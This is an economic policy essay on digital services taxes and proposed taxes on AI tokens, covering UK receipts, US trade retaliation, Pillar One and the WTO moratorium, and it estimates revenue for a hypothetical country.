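The UK's digital services tax raised £380 million in 2021–22, against a forecast of £275 million, and £808 million in 2024–25, according to the UK government's *Digital Services Tax Review Report* (2025). Receipts reached £944 million in 2025–26, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Companies Pay £944 Million in UK Digital Services Taxes* (2026). This contrasts with Bloomberg Government's opinion article *It's Time to Abandon Digital Services Taxes for a Superior System*, which calls low revenue the greatest weakness of such taxes. UK tax officials also found no avoidance or fraud, partly because a company cannot reduce a tax on revenue by inflating its costs.

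Euronews' *Taxing tech* (2026) reports an estimate by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, that a 5 per cent DST across the EU could raise €37.5 billion in 2026. That is nearly a fifth of the EU's 2025 budget and roughly ten times what the five countries collect now. The revenue would be higher because the tax would have a higher rate and a wider base and would apply in 27 countries.

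### Arguments for and against

Supporters often argue that companies should pay tax where value arises, and that users of a social network create part of its value by posting and by attracting other users. They say the users' country may take a share of the tax because existing rules give it none. The UK government (2019) justified its tax by the value that some digital businesses draw from "an active UK user base", and HMRC defines social media with that idea in mind.

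Opponents can accept the first premise and still reject the second, because users get a free service in return for what they contribute. No country taxes a foreign carmaker on the grounds that its customers recommend the car to their neighbours. The argument is weaker still for AI. The Chilean engineering firm pays for the drafts a model produces from its documents, which is an ordinary purchase. People who use a free chatbot and let the company train on their conversations are more like social media users, but they pay nothing that a DST could tax. A government that wants to tax tokens would do better to argue that some of the profit on a sale belongs to the customer's country, which doesn't depend on what users contribute.

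American officials regard the tax as a tariff in effect, because foreign sellers pay it and domestic sellers mostly do not. The thresholds exempt nearly all local companies, and American companies dominate the taxed services. British data partly support this view. According to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Digital Services Tax Mainly Hits US Companies, Data Shows* (2025), 18 of the 25 groups that paid the UK tax in 2023–24 were American. The American share of the tax paid is probably higher, since the largest platforms are American.

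The defence of these taxes is that their thresholds apply regardless of nationality. Seven of the groups that paid the British tax were not American. At a hearing in France's National Assembly, a speaker named the French advertising company Criteo and classified-ads site Leboncoin as examples of groups in the taxed categories, but did not say whether they had paid. This defence would not work for a tax on frontier AI models in a country with no frontier developers of its own, because every supplier would be foreign.

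Others object that local customers end up paying the tax. They argue that platforms have few close rivals and so raise their prices to cover it, leaving advertisers and small merchants to bear it. The British review found that some companies had passed on part of the cost. Google, for example, adds a surcharge of 2 per cent to advertisements shown in the UK and 5 per cent in Austria, the same as the tax rates.

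The surcharges are weaker evidence than they look. Advertisers bid for Google's slots in an auction, and one who expects a 2 per cent surcharge can bid 2 per cent less. Google would then pay the tax after all. Pricing theory also suggests that the answer depends on the seller's costs. A seller with market power chooses the price that maximises

profit = (1 − tax rate) × price × quantity − unit cost × quantity.

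If one more unit costs nothing to supply, a digital services tax cuts profit by the same proportion at every price. The most profitable price therefore does not change, and the seller bears the tax. Online advertising is close to this case, since showing one more advertisement costs almost nothing.

Tokens differ from advertising because each one uses computing power. With a unit cost of $1 and a 3 per cent tax, the seller sets its price as if the cost were $1.03. If the elasticity of demand is constant, the price rises by 3.1 per cent and customers pay the whole tax. Customers would therefore probably bear more of a tax on tokens than one on advertising. As with a withholding tax, their country's current account would improve only if the supplier absorbed the tax.

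Finally, European governments describe the DST as a stopgap, arguing that international rules have fallen behind, that reform is on its way, and that a country that waits loses revenue it can never recover. This argument gets weaker every year that the reform does not arrive, and a treasury that collects £944 million a year from the tax has little reason to hurry the reform. Defenders of DSTs can reply that without them the United States would have no reason to negotiate. The record supports this only partly, since the taxes brought the United States to a provisional deal in 2021 but have not got it to carry the deal out.

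### From the French tax to the 2021 truce

Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the government investigate foreign practices it considers unfair to American business and respond with tariffs. The government used it against France's digital services tax in 2019. On 2 June 2020 it opened similar investigations covering Austria, Brazil, the Czech Republic, the EU, India, Indonesia, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the UK (Crowell & Moring, *USTR Launches 301 Investigations into Digital Services Taxes*, 2020).

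The US Trade Representative (USTR), which runs such cases, found in January 2021 that the British tax was unreasonable or discriminatory, according to CCIA. That March it dropped the cases against Brazil, the Czech Republic, the EU and Indonesia, which had no such tax in force, and proposed lists of goods for tariffs on the other six countries, according to the tax news site VATupdate. The United States suspended its tariffs before they took effect.

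In October 2021, Austria, France, Italy, Spain and the UK agreed with the United States to remove their digital services taxes once Pillar One applied, and the United States agreed to give up its retaliatory tariffs, according to Tax Foundation's *Digital Services Taxes Europe*. Pillar One, the OECD's plan for sharing out the profits of the largest multinationals, would cover groups with revenue above €20 billion and a profit margin above 10 per cent. It would let the countries where their customers are tax a quarter of the profit above that margin.

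Suppose a group has revenue of €40 billion and profit of €12 billion. Under Pillar One, customers' countries could tax €2 billion of the €8 billion in profit above a 10 per cent margin. A country with 1 per cent of the group's sales could tax €20 million of that, which would raise €5 million at a 25 per cent rate. A 3 per cent DST on the group's €400 million of sales there would raise €12 million. If the group were an AI developer that made no profit, Pillar One would raise nothing, while the DST would still raise €12 million.

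Pillar One needed a treaty that included the United States, home to many of the groups it covers. Congressional staff estimated that the plan would cost the US Treasury $1.4 billion, a figure raised at a Treasury hearing in March 2024, according to the Tax Foundation. President Trump rejected the OECD deal on his first day back in office in January 2025. That November, the British review reported progress on Pillar One but no final agreement.

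### Withdrawals and threats

India ended its digital services taxes, known as the equalisation levy, in two steps, dropping a 2 per cent charge on foreign online sellers in August 2024 and a 6 per cent charge on online advertising in April 2025. The 2 per cent charge covered services that a foreign company sold online itself, which could have included paid chatbots and tokens, so it was broader than any of the European taxes in the table. If India's AI bill were $9 billion a year, a deliberately high assumption, the charge would have raised $180 million a year.

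In February 2025 the White House told the USTR to consider renewing the cases against France, Austria, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the UK, and to look into challenging Canada's tax under the North American trade agreement, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration warns France and other nations about tax on Big Tech*. Trump broke off trade talks with Canada on 27 June 2025, three days before the first payments under its tax were due, and on 29 June Canada announced that it would scrap the tax.

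The European taxes remained in place, and the US escalated its threats. In December 2025 the USTR said it might impose fees or restrictions on European service companies, TTNews reported. The firms it named included the software company SAP and Mistral, France's leading AI developer, so a dispute over taxes on American platforms could affect Europe's AI exports. The European Commission replied that its rules applied equally to all companies, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. In April 2026 the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said possible Section 301 actions were already in draft, according to *Digital services taxes target of draft Section 301 actions, USTR says* (Hubacker, 2026).

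On 15 June 2026 Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on French wine. The United States takes 21 per cent of French wine and spirits exports (South China Morning Post, *Trump threatens 100% tariff on French wines over digital tax*, 2026). On 26 June he extended the threat to all goods from any country that imposed a digital services tax and said that it would override trade agreements (CBS News, *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*, 2026). The EU, which had just ratified its trade deal with Washington, did not give way (Stan, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*, 2026).

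The next dispute, over fines, began on 23 July, when the Commission fined Google €890 million under the EU's competition rules for digital platforms. A day later Trump announced a Section 301 investigation of the EU. A trade consultant interviewed in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (Feng, 2026) points out that this kind of retaliation usually falls on exporters with no connection to technology. In the case of a DST, the finance ministry collects the revenue while exporters such as winemakers bear the cost of the retaliation.

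Other countries still plan or propose digital taxes. EconoFact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes* reports that Belgium plans a 3 per cent tax on advertising, intermediation and data for 2027, and CCIA lists proposals in Poland and South Korea. The USTR's (2026) November findings under Section 301 concern excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies, not digital taxes. So the five European taxes that prompted the 2021 truce have outlasted it, and the countries that withdrew their taxes received no share of any company's profits in return.

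### The UN protocol and the WTO moratorium

Governments that have given up on Pillar One can turn to the UN tax convention, whose draft protocol on cross-border services is due in 2027. The protocol could let customers' countries tax foreign suppliers that have no office there. However, it would bind only the countries that join, and the United States left the talks in February 2025. Payments to American AI companies would still fall under each country's existing tax treaty with the United States, if it has one.

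A customs duty would be another way to tax imported AI. In 1998, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed not to put customs duties on electronic transmissions, and they have since renewed this moratorium for a couple of years at a time. According to VATupdate, their ministerial meeting in March 2026 ended in deadlock, and members then extended the moratorium only until May.

WTO members have long disagreed about whether the moratorium covers only the act of transmission or also the content, such as a film, a program or a chatbot's answer. On the narrow reading, a country could have charged a duty on AI output all along. The duty would have been hard to collect, because customs officers value goods as they cross a border, and a model's answer arrives as data with no declaration attached. It would also be a tariff, so a country could not defend it as treating local and foreign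 suppliers alike. For a buying country, the end of the moratorium matters less than it seems, because a tax on the payment is an easier way to tax the same spending.

### A tax on tokens

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose a token tax, which is a surcharge applied at the point of sale on the use of an AI model. The supplier would pay a percentage of what it bills the customer. The tax would go to the customer's country, wherever the model runs, so countries without AI developers could also collect it. It would apply only to suppliers above a revenue threshold and only to final consumption, so tokens that a business buys for its own chatbot would be exempt.

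The cloud companies that rent out the computers would collect the tax. They would check the supplier's token count from outside. If that failed, they would apply an average rate for that type of model, much as Norway has used standard prices to tax oil. As a last resort, auditors would get access to the model. Irwin and colleagues admit that the first two methods are unsolved problems, since suppliers can conceal how many reasoning tokens a model used or substitute a cheaper model for the one the customer paid for.

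A buying country could avoid most of this administrative work by setting the tax as a percentage of the bill, because the authority would then need to know the amount paid, not the number of tokens sold. The authority could add the surcharge to the value added tax return that many foreign suppliers already file for their sales to households. The cloud company would be little help anyway, because it is usually abroad too.

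Counting tokens matters only if the tax is a fixed amount per token, but Irwin and colleagues seem to switch between that design and one in which the tax varies with the price. They argue that a token tax is steadier than a tax on computing operations because a 1,000-token reply bears the same tax after the supplier finds a cheaper way to produce it. That is true of a fixed amount, but under their own definition the tax falls if the supplier passes the saving on to customers.

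Falling prices are a problem for both designs. A fixed tax of 30 cents per million output tokens is 3 per cent of a $10 price. If the price fell 13-fold, to 77 cents, the same tax would be 39 per cent, and the government would have to keep revising its rates. A percentage tax adjusts with the price, but it raises less revenue if cheaper tokens lower the country's import bill. Irwin and colleagues also consider the objection that any surcharge slows the spread of cheap AI, and suggest waiting to impose the tax until AI is transforming growth.

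A firm can in principle evade the tax easily by running an open-weight model on its own servers, because it then buys no tokens. Irwin and colleagues want researchers to study registries of advanced chips and monitoring inside the hardware, but that would be a lot of surveillance for a small tax. At 3 per cent, few firms would bother to evade. The Chilean engineering firm spends $2,400 a year on tokens and would save $72. A company that spent $2.2 million, the average for Anthropic's larger customers, would save $66,000, which might pay part of an engineer's salary but not for the servers. At 30 per cent it would save $660,000 a year, and many such companies would at least work out whether running their own servers was worthwhile.

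The objection that the tax falls on business inputs is harder to dismiss. Suppose a government ignored the exemption and taxed revenue at 3 per cent at every stage. A developer sells tokens for 30 to an application firm, which sells its product for 100 to a reseller, which charges the customer 116. The government collects 0.9, 3 and 3.5 from the three firms. The total of 7.4 is 6.4 per cent of the final price, whereas a company that did all three jobs itself would pay only 3 per cent. Such a tax favours large integrated suppliers over the local application firms that keep most AI spending in the country.

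Exempting businesses removes this fault, but also most of the revenue. The tax then falls only on household subscriptions, which have a flat monthly price and no token bill, so it amounts to a slightly higher rate of value added tax.

### What 3 per cent would raise

The table applies a 3 per cent tax to the $204 million a year that the invented middle-income country spends on imported AI, and assumes that nobody buys less because of the tax. The rows with two large suppliers assume that each has 40 per cent of the market.

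| Design of the tax | Taxed revenue | Yearly receipts |
|---|---|---|
| All imported AI | $204 million | $6.1 million |
| Household subscriptions only | $60 million | $1.8 million |
| Two large suppliers only | $163 million | $4.9 million |
| Two large suppliers, first $34 million (£25 million) of each exempt, as in the UK | $95 million | $2.9 million |
| All imported AI, if each worker with access uses 100 million tokens a month | $2,460 million | $74 million |

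If the country collects a fifth of its GDP in taxes, $6.1 million is 0.006 per cent of its revenue. If suppliers passed on the whole charge, the treasury would lose about $1.1 million of that, because firms would deduct the cost from their taxable profit. Britain spent £6.3 million, about $8.7 million, setting up its digital services tax, which is more than this country would collect in the first year.

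Retaliation could cost much more. If the country sells $10 billion of goods a year to the United States, a tariff that cut those sales by 0.1 per cent would cost its exporters $10 million. The AI import bill would have to grow to more than 160 times its present size, reaching $33 billion or 6.7 per cent of GDP, for a 3 per cent tax to raise 1 per cent of the government's revenue.
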